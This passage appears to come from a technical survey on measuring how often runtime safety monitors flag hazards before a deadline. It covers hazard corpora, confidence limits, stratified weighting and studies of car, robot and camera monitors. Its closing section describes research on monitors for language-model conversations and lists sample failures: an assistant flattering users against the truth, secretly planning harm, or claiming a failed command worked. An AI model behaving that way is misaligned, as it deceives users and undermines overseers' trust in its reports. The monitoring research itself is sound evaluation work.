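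The official scores differ from C(T) too. In the Nexar challenge, each test clip that leads up to an event ends 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, and a model estimates how likely a collision is. The organisers compute the average precision for each of the three groups and take the mean. This rewards timely recognition, because the clips leave out the images just before the event. But average precision, like AUPR, doesn't show how many events a model detects at a given false alarm rate.

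The groups also leave out the most sudden events, because a clip that ends 1.5 seconds before the event exists only if the alert time is earlier than that. Suppose 40 of 100 events meet this condition and a monitor detects 36 of them in time. It has detected 90% of the group, but only 36% of all events early enough for a car that needs 1.5 seconds to react.

COOOL's score hardly penalises delay. One of its three parts is the share of images for which a system correctly judges whether the driver has reacted. In a ten-second video, a system that notices the reaction a second late is still right on 90% of the images. The other two parts measure how well the system picks out and names the hazardous object. The organisers supply boxes around the objects in each image, so competitors only have to decide which objects are hazards. A monitor in a car would have to find the objects itself. This difference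 matters most for distant hazards, which look small in the image. More than 10,000 of COOOL's labels mark objects smaller than 50 by 50 pixels.

### Why still images are not enough

Many of the best-known collections of unfamiliar road objects test monitors on single images. Fishyscapes adds objects to street scenes digitally, SegmentMeIfYouCan marks unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, and CODA gathers unusual objects from existing driving datasets. Single-image tests cannot show whether a monitor that recognises a sofa in one picture would have recognised it a second earlier, when it appeared half the size.

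Evaluators cannot compute C(T) from a single image, because C(T) requires a delay and a single image has no start time or deadline. They also cannot work out coverage from the hit rate on single images, as the calculation for 14 images showed.

### Five kinds of unfamiliar image

Still images nevertheless help identify which kinds of hazard a corpus needs. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2024) introduces BROAD, a benchmark of 12 image sets that cover five types of difference from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These include new classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated pictures of familiar objects, and photographs with strong blur, noise, snow or brightening.

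The fifth kind is a picture that shows two familiar classes, so neither label is correct. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects and passes a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat". As a check, they tested similar pictures with only one of the classes. Detectors did little better than guessing on those, so they had been responding to the second object.

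The table shows the AUROC of three detectors and a combination of eight on one of the two tested networks. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Kind of image | Confidence in top answer | Mahalanobis distance, last layer | Mahalanobis distance, all layers | Combination of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 91% | 97% | 89% | 95% |
| Adversarial attacks | 58% | 75% | 86% | 83% |
| Generated images | 65% | 69% | 72% | 78% |
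| Blur, noise, snow, brightness | 79% | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Two classes in one image | 72% | 63% | 26% | 73% |

A developer who tested only new classes would choose the last-layer distance, which reaches 97% on them but 63% on images with two classes. The version that uses all layers does best on blur and similar damage, but it scores images with two classes as more ordinary than images that really are ordinary. The results also depend on the network, since the last-layer distance had the best average of any single detector on this network and the third-worst on the other.

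The combination performed more evenly across the five kinds, averaging 84% compared with 78% for the best single detector. On the other network, the gain was only two points.

For attacks and damaged images, the detectors ranked in much the same order whether the target was every altered image or only those the network got wrong. This seems to conflict with Guérin and colleagues' finding that the best monitor depends on the target. But the comparison left out the network's errors on unaltered images, which an OOD detector is most likely to miss.

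"Out-of-distribution" is too broad a class for a hazard corpus. Each entry should record the kind of difference between the input and the training data, so that evaluators can report a separate figure for each kind.

### When nobody can quantify what is missing

Developers can count the episodes in a corpus, but they often cannot calculate what share of possible hazards it represents. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, uses "coverage" to mean how well the test data represent the OOD inputs that a monitor should intercept. Under this guideline, developers should quantify coverage if they can. If they can justify why they cannot, they may use categories to argue for coverage instead.

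Developers can use a Zwicky box, a grid of all combinations of a few characteristics, to check what a hazard corpus covers. With three types of object (rigid, soft and living), three light conditions and two positions on the road, the grid has 18 cells. The developers then show that the corpus has episodes for every cell or explain why a cell doesn't matter. This argument depends on which characteristics they choose, because a grid without weather would look complete even if the corpus had no fog.

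If the categories are incomplete too, Poretschkin and colleagues ask for tests on other available OOD datasets, preferably from a related application, with reasons for the choice. Developers should also create artificial OOD data from their own data. For example, they could remove all images with animals, retrain the model on the rest and check whether the monitor flags the removed images.

For each kind of input, developers must also set a maximum detection time that suits the planned reaction, and a limit on how often detection may fail. Together these amount to a requirement on C(T). Developers should document any changes they make to the test data or the monitor during the tests, for example because the first results were poor. The catalogue contains no minimum number of test cases or minimum detection rate, so much depends on whether the assessor accepts the developers' reasons.

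## How is coverage estimated from a corpus?

An evaluator with a finished monitor and a hazard corpus can estimate coverage in six steps:

1. Freeze the monitor, its threshold and the model it watches, and measure the false alarm rate at that threshold on ordinary recordings.
2. Replay each episode from some time before its start, so that a monitor that accumulates evidence has the same history as on the road.
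3. Record the delay from the start of the episode to the first flag, or infinity if no flag comes.
4. Count the episode as covered if the delay is within the required time. A late flag is a miss, just like no flag at all.
5. Divide the number of covered episodes by the number of all episodes.
6. State how far the result could be from the true coverage.

The counting method comes from fault injection. Arlat and colleagues estimate C(t) as N(t)/n, where n is the number of experiments and N(t) is the number in which the event of interest had occurred by time t. One replay of the corpus gives the whole curve, because the evaluator can compare the same delays with any deadline. But Arlat and colleagues assume that the experiments are independent and randomly sampled in the proportions in which faults occur in operation. A hazard corpus seldom meets either condition, so N(t)/n usually needs correcting.

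### The exact binomial interval

Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 episodes in time. Its true coverage might be 92% or 97%, since another 100 episodes would give a slightly different count. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is a common way to state this uncertainty. Its lower limit is the coverage at which a result this good would be just barely plausible. If the monitor covers x of n episodes, the lower limit L is the value that satisfies

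Σ (n choose k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(n − k) = 0.05, summed from k = x to k = n

If the monitor covers 95 of 100 episodes, L is 89.8%. If its true coverage were lower than L, it would have had less than a 5% chance of covering 95 or more. Software usually computes L as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For this example, the two-sided interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%.

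If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with new episodes, the one-sided limit would exceed the true coverage in at most 5% of the tests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, proves this for every sample size. The proof also shows that the limit is usually a little too cautious, because the count must be a whole number and this usually keeps the error rate below 5%.

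Small differences in coverage can greatly change how long a system is expected to run before failing. Arlat and colleagues found 18 untolerated faults in 4,019 experiments, which gave 95% limits on coverage of 99.34% and 99.70%. Under their more optimistic assumptions, the network would run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before failing, but the uncertainty in coverage alone meant that this figure could be anywhere from 800 to 4,000.

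### How many episodes without a miss?

The calculation is simplest when the monitor misses nothing. If its coverage is C, the chance of no miss in n independent episodes is Cⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(C)

which is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate. The table rounds up to whole episodes and adds the number needed if the test plan allows one miss.

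| Coverage to show, at 95% confidence | Episodes with no miss | Episodes with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.98% | 14,978 | 23,718 |

The last row is the target that Pai derived for the runway-sign detector. Cui and colleagues' simulated scenarios, the largest of the three corpora compared earlier, contain 4,810 episodes, less than a third of the number needed to show that the target is met, even with a perfect record.

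A monitor with better than the 99% coverage that such a test is meant to show can still easily fail it. The chance of getting through 299 episodes without a miss is only 22% for a monitor with a true coverage of 99.5%, and 74% for one with 99.9%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore includes power analysis to choose the number of test cases so that a good enough system is likely to pass. For example, passing a test of 2,000 episodes that allows up to 12 misses still shows 99% coverage at 95% confidence, and the 99.5% monitor passes about 79% of the time.

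Evaluators have to fix the number of episodes and the allowed misses in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alerts from a detector of AI-written text and warns that the limit no longer holds if the results influence when the test stops. A monitor with exactly 99% coverage has a 5% chance of passing the 299-episode test. If its developers can start again with 299 new episodes after every failure, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

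### Weighting the classes

So far, every episode has counted equally. That is right only if the corpus contains hazards in the proportions in which they occur on the road, and the ways of collecting them make that unlikely. Evaluators can correct for this with stratified estimation. They divide the corpus into classes, or strata, estimate coverage in each class and weight the results by the operational profile:

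C = Σ w × c

where c is the coverage in a class and w is that class's share of hazards in real use. An invented corpus of 400 episodes shows how large the correction can be.

| Class | Flagged in time | Coverage, c | 95% interval | Weight, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 98% | 0.2 |
| Animals | 120 of 150 | 80% | 73% to 86% | 0.2 |
| Fog | 25 of 50 | 50% | 36% to 64% | 0.6 |

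The pooled figure is 335 of 400, or 83.75%. With the operational weights, coverage is 0.2 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 65%. The pooled figure is too high because half of the corpus is debris, which the monitor handles well, while most of the hazards on this road network are fog.

The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

SE = √( Σ w² × c × (1 − c) / n )

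where n is now the number of episodes in a class. It comes to 4.3 points. Fog accounts for 97% of the sum under the root, because it has the largest weight, the fewest episodes and a coverage of 50%, where the count is most variable.

The developers can use this to decide which kind of episode to collect more of. Another 100 debris episodes would leave the standard error at 4.3 points, while another 100 fog episodes would cut it to 2.6. If the developers could start again with 400 episodes, they would minimize the standard error by making each class's share proportional to w × √(c × (1 − c)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. They would collect 41 debris episodes, 76 animal episodes and 283 fog episodes, and the standard error would be 2.1 points.

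The rule needs a rough estimate of each c before the test, and it fails for a class in which the monitor has missed nothing yet. The estimated variance for that class is zero, so the rule would assign it no further episodes, even if the monitor has been tested on only five recordings from it. Each class therefore needs a minimum number of episodes.

A weighted estimate can use old recordings even if they don't follow the operational distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that developers often have such test cases, and that labelling them more precisely is easier than creating new representative ones. If labels show which recordings contain fog, for example, those recordings can be weighted to match how often fog occurs on the road.

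Coverage estimates from fault injection also need weights. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) study programs in which a stray particle flips one bit of memory. If a value sits in memory for seven processor cycles before the program reads it, flipping a given bit in any of those cycles has the same result, so testers run one experiment to represent all seven. Their example has 108 combinations of bit and cycle but needs only eight experiments. If four fail, the unweighted count gives a coverage of 50%, but those four represent 28 combinations, so the correct figure is 1 − 28/108, or 74.1%. In one real program, leaving out the weights lowered the coverage figure from 87% to 54%.

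### When the weights are uncertain

Developers can rarely be sure of a figure such as "60% of hazards are fog", and they have little practice to draw on. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, knew of only two recent works on testing machine learning that explicitly considered the operational profile.

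They should therefore repeat the calculation with other plausible weights. If fog's weight drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other two classes share the rest equally, coverage rises from 65% to 72.5%. At 0.8 it falls to 57.5%. An error of 0.1 in fog's weight shifts the result by 3.75 points, almost as much as the standard error, and collecting more recordings will not reduce that shift. Whatever the weights, overall coverage of these three classes lies between the coverage of the worst class and that of the best, here 50% and 95%. Publishing the coverage for each class lets others apply their own weights.

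The same classes can be reweighted for a different place. With weights of 0.5 for debris, 0.4 for animals and 0.1 for fog, the monitor's coverage would be 84.5%. This assumes that it handles fog equally well in both places, which may not be true if one has sea fog and the other has smoke from burning fields. Folkesson and Karlsson (1999) dealt with a similar problem on a microprocessor in *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*. The share of undetected errors varied by more than five percentage points with the program's input, and they proposed a method to predict coverage for one input sequence from experiments with another.

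### Limits for a stratified estimate

A standard error is adequate for a coverage of 65%, but not for the high coverage that safety requires. If the monitor had flagged all 400 episodes in time, the formula would give a coverage of 100% with a standard error of zero. In *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) examined this weakness in their earlier confidence limits, which relied on a normal approximation, and developed limits that did not need that approximation.

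A simple alternative is to compute an exact limit for each class and combine them. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does this for a perception system by dividing situations into bins and estimating the probability of detection in each with a Clopper–Pearson interval. It splits the permitted chance of error equally among the bins, so that all the intervals hold at once with the stated confidence. With three classes and a permitted chance of error of 5%, each class gets 1.67%. For a perfect record on 200, 150 and 50 episodes, the lower limits are 98.0%, 97.3% and 92.1%, and the weighted total is 94.3%.

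This is more cautious than necessary, because it allows for bad luck in all three classes at once. The evaluator can instead use a joint confidence region, which contains every combination of class coverages that would give the observed result with reasonable probability, and take the lowest weighted coverage in it. For the perfect record, the worst combination with at least a 5% chance of producing that record has 100% coverage of debris and animals and 94.2% coverage of fog, or 96.5% overall. If the same 400 episodes had been a random sample of hazards on the road, the evaluator would not need to divide them into classes, and the lower limit would be 99.3%.

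The difficulty grows once there are misses, because the evaluator must decide which other results would count as equally good or better. Powell and colleagues compared three statistics for deciding this. One keeps each class's results separate in a vector instead of merging them into a single number. It often gave more cautious limits than the other two, but it was the only one they could feasibly compute.

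The same group also tried Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution for the coverage of each class and update it with the results. If every coverage from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first, the fog results lead to a beta distribution with parameters 26 and 26, and the other classes work the same way. The weighted sum of the three beta distributions has no convenient formula, but its mean (64.8%) and standard deviation (4.2 points) are easy to calculate. In *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) use moments like these to choose a matching curve from the Pearson system, a family of standard distributions. They then read the confidence limit off the curve.

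In *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998), one Bayesian method gave valid limits for both hypothetical systems tested. These limits were much less conservative than the frequentist ones, but still more conservative than those from a simple random sample. Two hypothetical systems are weak evidence for a general recommendation, and a prior can dominate the result when a class has few episodes.

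### Episodes from the same drive

All these limits assume that the episodes are independent. Ten fog episodes from one morning share the road, the light, the camera and the fog, so if the monitor misses the first, it will probably miss some of the others. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a reconnaissance robot, gives the same warning about repeated frames from one exposure.

If each drive contributes m episodes, and the results of two episodes from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the coverage estimate grows by a factor of

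1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 50 fog episodes in the example come from five mornings, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the episodes provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. The standard error of the weighted coverage rises from 4.3 to 8.2 points. Recording a sixth foggy morning would reduce this error far more than finding another ten episodes from the existing five.

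The effect on a perfect record can be even larger. In the extreme case, the monitor catches either all or none of the episodes in each drive. If 300 episodes come from 30 such drives, they count as only 30 trials, and the lower limit on coverage is 90.5% instead of 99%.

Evaluators often don't know ρ, but they can estimate the uncertainty in coverage by resampling. They draw whole drives at random, with replacement, until they have as many as the corpus contains, then recompute the coverage. They repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results reflects the dependence within drives, because all episodes from a drive are drawn together. With only five foggy mornings to draw from, this estimate of the uncertainty is rough.

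A thousand simulated variations of one cut-in count as closer to one example than to a thousand when we estimate how the monitor handles cut-ins in general.

### Recordings that end too soon

A recording may end before the monitor raises a flag and before the required time has passed, because the clip is short or the driver has already swerved. Nobody can then tell whether the flag would have come in time. Statisticians call such data censored. Arlat and colleagues had this problem when estimating C(∞), the ceiling of the curve. They watched each experiment for a limited time and counted any later success as a failure, so their estimate was always pessimistic.

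A recording that runs for at least T after the episode starts is easy to count in C(T), because a flag after T is a miss. If a recording ends before T without a flag, the analyst must decide how to count it. Suppose there are 100 episodes and T is 1.4 seconds. The monitor flags 60 episodes within 0.7 seconds. At 0.7 seconds, 20 of the other recordings end. The monitor flags ten of the remaining 20 by 1.4 seconds.

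Counting the 20 short recordings as misses gives a coverage of 70 of 100, or 70%. Leaving them out gives 70 of 80, or 87.5%, which is too high because it removes only episodes in which the monitor had been slow. A survival curve uses each recording for as long as it lasts. After 0.7 seconds, 40% of the episodes still have no flag. Among those whose recordings continue, half are flagged by the deadline, so an estimated 20% of all episodes remain without a flag and coverage is 80%. The Kaplan–Meier method repeats this calculation each time a flag occurs.

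The survival curve assumes that the recordings that ended early would have continued like the others. If the driver swerved early because the hazard was obvious, the monitor might have detected those hazards more easily too, and 80% would be too low. Without any assumption about those recordings, the data show only that between 70 and 90 of the 100 episodes would have been covered.

Arlat and Crouzet instead fitted a simple model with a ceiling and an exponential delay, derived worst-case confidence limits for its parameters, and studied how cutting off the measurements affects them. The model gives a smooth curve from little data, but a monitor that accumulates evidence over a fixed number of images will not have an exponential delay.

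Censoring makes average delays especially unreliable. Arlat and colleagues describe three ways to compute one. Suppose the evaluator watches 100 episodes for 10 seconds each, and the monitor flags 80 of them after 1 second on average. The mean over the flagged episodes is 1 second. If each unflagged episode counts as 10 seconds, the mean over all episodes is 2.8 seconds. Dividing the total time by the number of flags gives 3.5 seconds. Arlat and colleagues used the first method, which they acknowledge is optimistic. C(T) can be estimated without choosing among these methods, as long as the recordings last until the deadline.

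### Tuning on the test episodes

The developers must also not have adjusted the frozen monitor in the first step to these episodes. Even choosing the version that scores best on them inflates the result. If ten versions all have a true coverage of 80% and their misses are unrelated, the best of them will score about 86% on a corpus of 100 episodes but 80% on new episodes.

Researchers often neglect this kind of precaution. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) list ten common flaws in experiments on testing neural networks. They examined 30 papers from leading software engineering venues, and every one dealt inadequately with at least three of these flaws. They recommend a process in which developers may use failures from the generated tests to retrain or repair the model, but judge whether it is ready on an independent test set that matches the conditions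 of use. For a hazard corpus, developers should assign each drive entirely to tuning or to testing, because splitting a drive would put near copies of the tuning episodes in the test set.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have calibrated a system to pass a test that allows no failures. If the corpus contains only hazards, they could pass by lowering the threshold until the monitor flags nearly everything, so the first step includes the false alarm rate.

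### Higher coverage without more safety

Schirmeier and colleagues argue that coverage ratios should not be used to compare programs. They show this with a tiny program that stores the letters "Hi" in memory, reads them back and outputs them. It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 128 combinations of bit and cycle in which a flip could occur. A flip makes the output wrong in 48 of them, so coverage is 62.5%. They then add four instructions at the beginning that do nothing. The program now runs for 12 cycles, giving 192 combinations. The same 48 still make the output wrong, but coverage rises to 75%.

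Excluding faults that strike memory the program never reads afterwards would not stop the added instructions from raising the ratio. Schirmeier and colleagues point out that these instructions could read the memory and discard the result.

The same thing happened with a real protection scheme. Schirmeier and colleagues added checksums and duplicate data to a test program, and its coverage rose from 87.1% to 98.8%. But the protected version ran about 32 times as long and used more memory, so faults had far more chances to occur, and the number of combinations that led to a failure grew almost sixfold. They recommend comparing this number instead of coverage. Testers who have tried only a sample of the possible faults can estimate it by multiplying the share that caused a failure by the total number of possible faults.

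Easy hazards have the same effect on a corpus as the idle instructions have on the program. If developers add 600 episodes of broken-down lorries on straight roads to the 400 episodes in the example, and the monitor flags every lorry in time, the pooled coverage rises from 83.75% to 93.5%, although the monitor still misses the same 65 episodes.

Fixed operational weights prevent this between classes but not within them. Adding another 200 large, conspicuous pieces of debris would raise the debris class from 95% to 97.5% and, at a weight of 0.2, raise the total by half a percentage point. Narrower classes, such as small debris at night, reduce this effect but contain fewer episodes each.

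Coverage can mislead even if every weight is right. One car might meet 10 hazards in 1,000 hours and miss 2, a coverage of 80%. Another, which follows other vehicles more closely, might meet 40 in the same time and miss 4, a coverage of 90%. The second car has higher coverage but misses twice as many hazards. To compare the two, evaluators need the rate of missed hazards per hour, which is the hazard rate multiplied by 1 − C(T).

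The ratio is a fair basis for comparing two monitors on the same episodes, with the same deadlines and false alarm rate, because the denominator is the same for both. The comparison is also more sensitive than the separate intervals suggest. If one monitor covers 335 of the 400 episodes and the other covers 345, their 95% intervals still share about two thirds of their width. But most episodes give the same result for both monitors and so don't help show which is better, and McNemar's test uses only the rest. If the second monitor alone covers 14 episodes and the first alone covers 4, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 3% of tests between equally good monitors.

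## How do monitors score when a late flag counts as a miss?

None of the six studies in this section reports C(T). Two measure how long monitors take to raise a flag, which is enough to compute or bound it. A third also measures the deadline and finds that alarms often come after it. The other three are useful mainly as evidence about detection without a deadline.

### Image scores and forecast errors

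*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, has missed a person in an image. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with features of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It is trained to map the two sets of features to vectors that point in similar directions if the detector has found everyone and in different directions otherwise. It raises a flag when the angle between the vectors is large.

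The test set had 2,693 photographs with 10,777 labelled people, of whom the detector found 64.3%. With the new monitor's threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three OOD methods raised the detection rate only slightly, to between 65.1% and 65.5%. That fits Guérin and colleagues' finding that networks also make errors on familiar images. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the new monitor was trained on labelled failures.

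The new monitor raised the average from 29.1% to 34.2% on cartoons, sketches, tattoos and other unusual pictures. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for these pictures too, but this contradicts its results table.

These results are for single images, so they cannot give C(T). The 84.5% is also not the share of unsafe images that the monitor catches. Suppose the detector misses 30 people in one picture of a crowd and one person in each of ten other pictures. A monitor that rejects only the crowd picture removes 30 of the 40 misses but catches only one of the 11 unsafe images.

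The monitor also takes time to run because every image must pass through a second large network. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only every few images of a video to reduce computation. In the earlier example of a car with 14 images before its deadline, checking every fifth image would leave two or three chances to raise the flag.

An older approach builds the deadline into the monitor's task. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, predicted how close a vehicle would come to breaking a safety requirement. One requirement was to stay within 5 metres of the centreline. For this, they tracked the vehicle's distance from the line minus 5 metres, which is zero or more when the vehicle breaks the requirement. Their monitors forecast this value from its recent history and, in most cases, the network's recent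 outputs. They tested the monitors on a simulated taxiing aircraft and a simulated car.

Each forecast is a range of values, and the monitor uses the pessimistic end. If the most likely distance is 4.2 metres but there is a 2.5% chance of more than 5.3, a monitor set to the 2.5% level uses 5.3 and raises the alarm.

In the main comparison of forecast errors, the monitors forecast three seconds ahead, the minimum time the researchers allowed for a person to take over. A driver who needs all three seconds can use a warning only if it comes three seconds before the violation. The study's error measure averages over all three seconds, so it includes the part of the forecast that comes too late for that driver to use.

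The car data had 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds, and about a third included a violation. The aircraft dataset was more than a hundred times larger. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for forecasting, was best at predicting imminent violations. At the 95th percentile, its relative error was 0.005 for the aircraft's distance from the centreline and 0.098 for the car's. C(T) can't be calculated from these errors because it is based on the share of violations flagged at least three seconds ahead.

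### What an average delay reveals about C(T)

In *STREAM-OOD*, a 2026 workshop paper, Khalili, Bardey and Smyth measured delay on continuous video. They collected 1,440 hours of footage from traffic cameras at 30 New York intersections. The footage contains 679 events, such as snow, construction work, a rare vehicle or a tilted camera. The researchers added some of the camera faults artificially. Events last from about three minutes to more than 12 hours and take up 701 of the 1,440 hours.

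Their monitor scores how unusual each image is and uses recent scores to estimate whether conditions have changed. A small network adjusts the monitor's assumed probability of a change based on the latest scores and how fast they are rising. The table compares this monitor with CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier, and with versions that keep the assumed probability fixed.

| Method | Mean delay | False alarms per hour |
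|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Fixed probability | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Fixed probability, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Learned probability | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The learned version is better on both measures, so its lead does not come from raising more false alarms. On ten intersections outside its training data, its mean delay was 3.2 and it raised 1.7 false alarms an hour.

A mean delay is not enough to draw the C(T) curve, but it does limit how low the curve can be. If the mean is 3, no more than a tenth of the events can have a delay of 30 or longer, because those events alone would already account for the whole mean. In general,

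C(T) ≥ 1 − mean delay / T

so C(30) is at least 90%. This bound includes undetected events, because Khalili and colleagues count the full length of an event as its delay if the monitor never flags it. It holds as long as T is shorter than the shortest event. For a T of 3 or less, the bound is zero and says nothing.

Khalili and colleagues define the delay in images but do not give the frame rate, so the delay in seconds is unknown. A delay of 30 images lasts one second at 30 images a second, but 30 seconds at one image a second. That difference may matter little for a camera that counts traffic, but it would determine whether a car could use the monitor.

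The scoring also favors alarms that are already on. If an alert starts an hour before the snow and is still active when the snow begins, its delay is zero, and it does not count as a false alarm because it overlaps the event. A monitor that is on for much of the day could therefore get a short mean delay partly by luck.

At 1.6 false alarms an hour, there would be about 1,180 false alarms in the 739 hours without an event, compared with 679 events. These recordings contain an event about every two hours, far more often than a car would meet a serious hazard.

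### Testing whether the robot can still recover

Earlier examples calculated the required time from speed and braking distance. No such formula exists for a robot arm about to drop a block, but the deadline can be measured in a simulator. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured such deadlines for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

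The study ran 1,562 simulated attempts at moving objects, of which 262 failed. During each attempt, it saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot every eight or ten steps. The robot could then try again several times from any saved moment, with small random disturbances, to show how often it succeeded. A moment counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. The last recoverable moment is the deadline for an alarm.

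They tried two responses. In the first, the robot carried on. In the second, it paused, put down anything it was holding, backed away and started again from its new position. The results below are for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two models, which failed 66 times on a set of 481 task variants. Each attempt could last at most 220 steps.

| Response | Failures with a recoverable moment | Median deadline |
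|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Pause and draw back | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | Step 64 |

In 32 of the 66 failures, neither response gave the robot an even chance of recovering at any saved moment. If evaluators count these as misses, as they would for a car that comes over a hill too fast to stop, even a perfect monitor has a coverage of at most 52%. A better recovery procedure could raise this limit without any change to the monitor, and a worse one would lower it. When the researchers weakened the same model so that it failed more often, drawing back reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87.

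The deadline also depends on how much time the robot has left. In a side experiment with the other model, π0.5, the robot got a fresh time allowance after each restart instead of the rest of the original 220 steps, and the median deadline moved 30 steps later.

One monitor raises an alarm if the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. It flagged 87.9% of the failures in the OpenVLA-OFT attempts, but at step 133 on average, long after the median deadline. It also stopped 7.25% of the successful attempts, although its threshold was meant to limit this to 5%. It flagged 51.9% of the failures in the π0.5 attempts, at step 129 on average.

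When the robot carried on, every monitor was late in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a deadline. Only 14 of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures had a deadline under that response, so timely alarms could cover at most roughly a tenth of the 66. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues plot each monitor's share of late alarms, but only among failures with both an alarm and a deadline. Computing C(T) exactly would also require the number of failures that had a deadline but no alarm.

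They also calculated whether stopping the robot and starting over at every alarm would be worthwhile. They counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset, which makes a full 220 steps equal to about 0.23 resets. A needless stop adds a reset and another attempt, or about 1.3 resets. With 13.7% of attempts failing, even a monitor that stopped every failure at the first step would waste more than it saved if it stopped more than about 3% of the successful attempts. For the real monitor, which saves less time because it is late, the limit was 1%.

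The real monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on five common measures of detection and timing, but in none of the 15 comparisons based on cost relative to never intervening. Some monitors did save money on a weakened robot that failed in about a third of its attempts. The costs are assumptions, and nothing in these simulations could get hurt or break. Many more false alarms would be acceptable if a failure could injure someone rather than just waste a minute.

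### Would a random alarm or a clock do as well?

A high share of late alarms doesn't prove that a monitor is slow, because when the deadline comes early, most alarms raised at random are late too. If a robot has 220 steps and the deadline is at step 60, an alarm at a random step is late 73% of the time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found about the same share when they placed random alarms in the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. One of their monitors, which reads the robot model's internal features, had timing they could not distinguish from random on the main set of tasks.

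Evaluators can run the same control on a hazard corpus. They keep the same flagged episodes, move each flag to a random moment in its episode, recompute C(T), and repeat this many times. If the monitor's actual coverage falls within the range of the random results, the control gives no evidence that its timing is better than chance. The control has to use the same episodes because random alarms do much better when deadlines are late. In the New York recordings, a random alarm has almost an even chance of landing inside an event.

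Beating random alarms is still a weak result. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues inverted the scores of the hand-movement monitor so that it raised alarms when the robot was moving well. This deliberately wrong monitor beat random alarms on cost in all four settings they tested.

Episode length can also reveal whether an attempt failed. All 262 failures in the robot study ended when time ran out at step 220, whereas a typical success took about 100 steps. A score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000 in every data split the researchers checked. When they scored the hand-movement monitor only on an early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

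Stopping a robot at a fixed time, without sensors or any information about what it is doing, can even work better than using a monitor. A rule that always stopped the OpenVLA-OFT robot at step 168 required 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, compared with 0.084 more for the hand-movement monitor.

A monitor can also score well on video by timing alone. If every hazard clip lasts 40 seconds and every normal clip 20, an alarm that always sounds at 30 seconds catches every hazard with no false alarms. Making the clips equal in length is not enough if the hazard always starts at the same point. Evaluators should therefore vary both clip length and hazard start time, and also test a monitor that uses only elapsed time.

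### What does "in time" mean for text?

For a language model, the deadline for a flag depends on what happens to the output. If the system holds back each reply until a monitor has scored it, every flag comes before the user sees anything, so coverage falls only when the monitor fails to flag something. If the reply appears word by word, the flag has to come before the harmful passage, and if the model can send e-mails or delete files, it has to come before the model does so. If a reviewer uses the flag to decide whether to suspend an account, the deadline may be hours away.

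Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested monitors that read whole conversations. A guard model, a language model trained to recognise unsafe conversations, may already have seen examples of any known failure, so they trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure and tested them on those seven. The German guideline similarly suggests removing all animals from the training data. The test set has 10,235 conversations with these failures. In some, the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth, secretly plans something harmful, or claims that a failed command worked.

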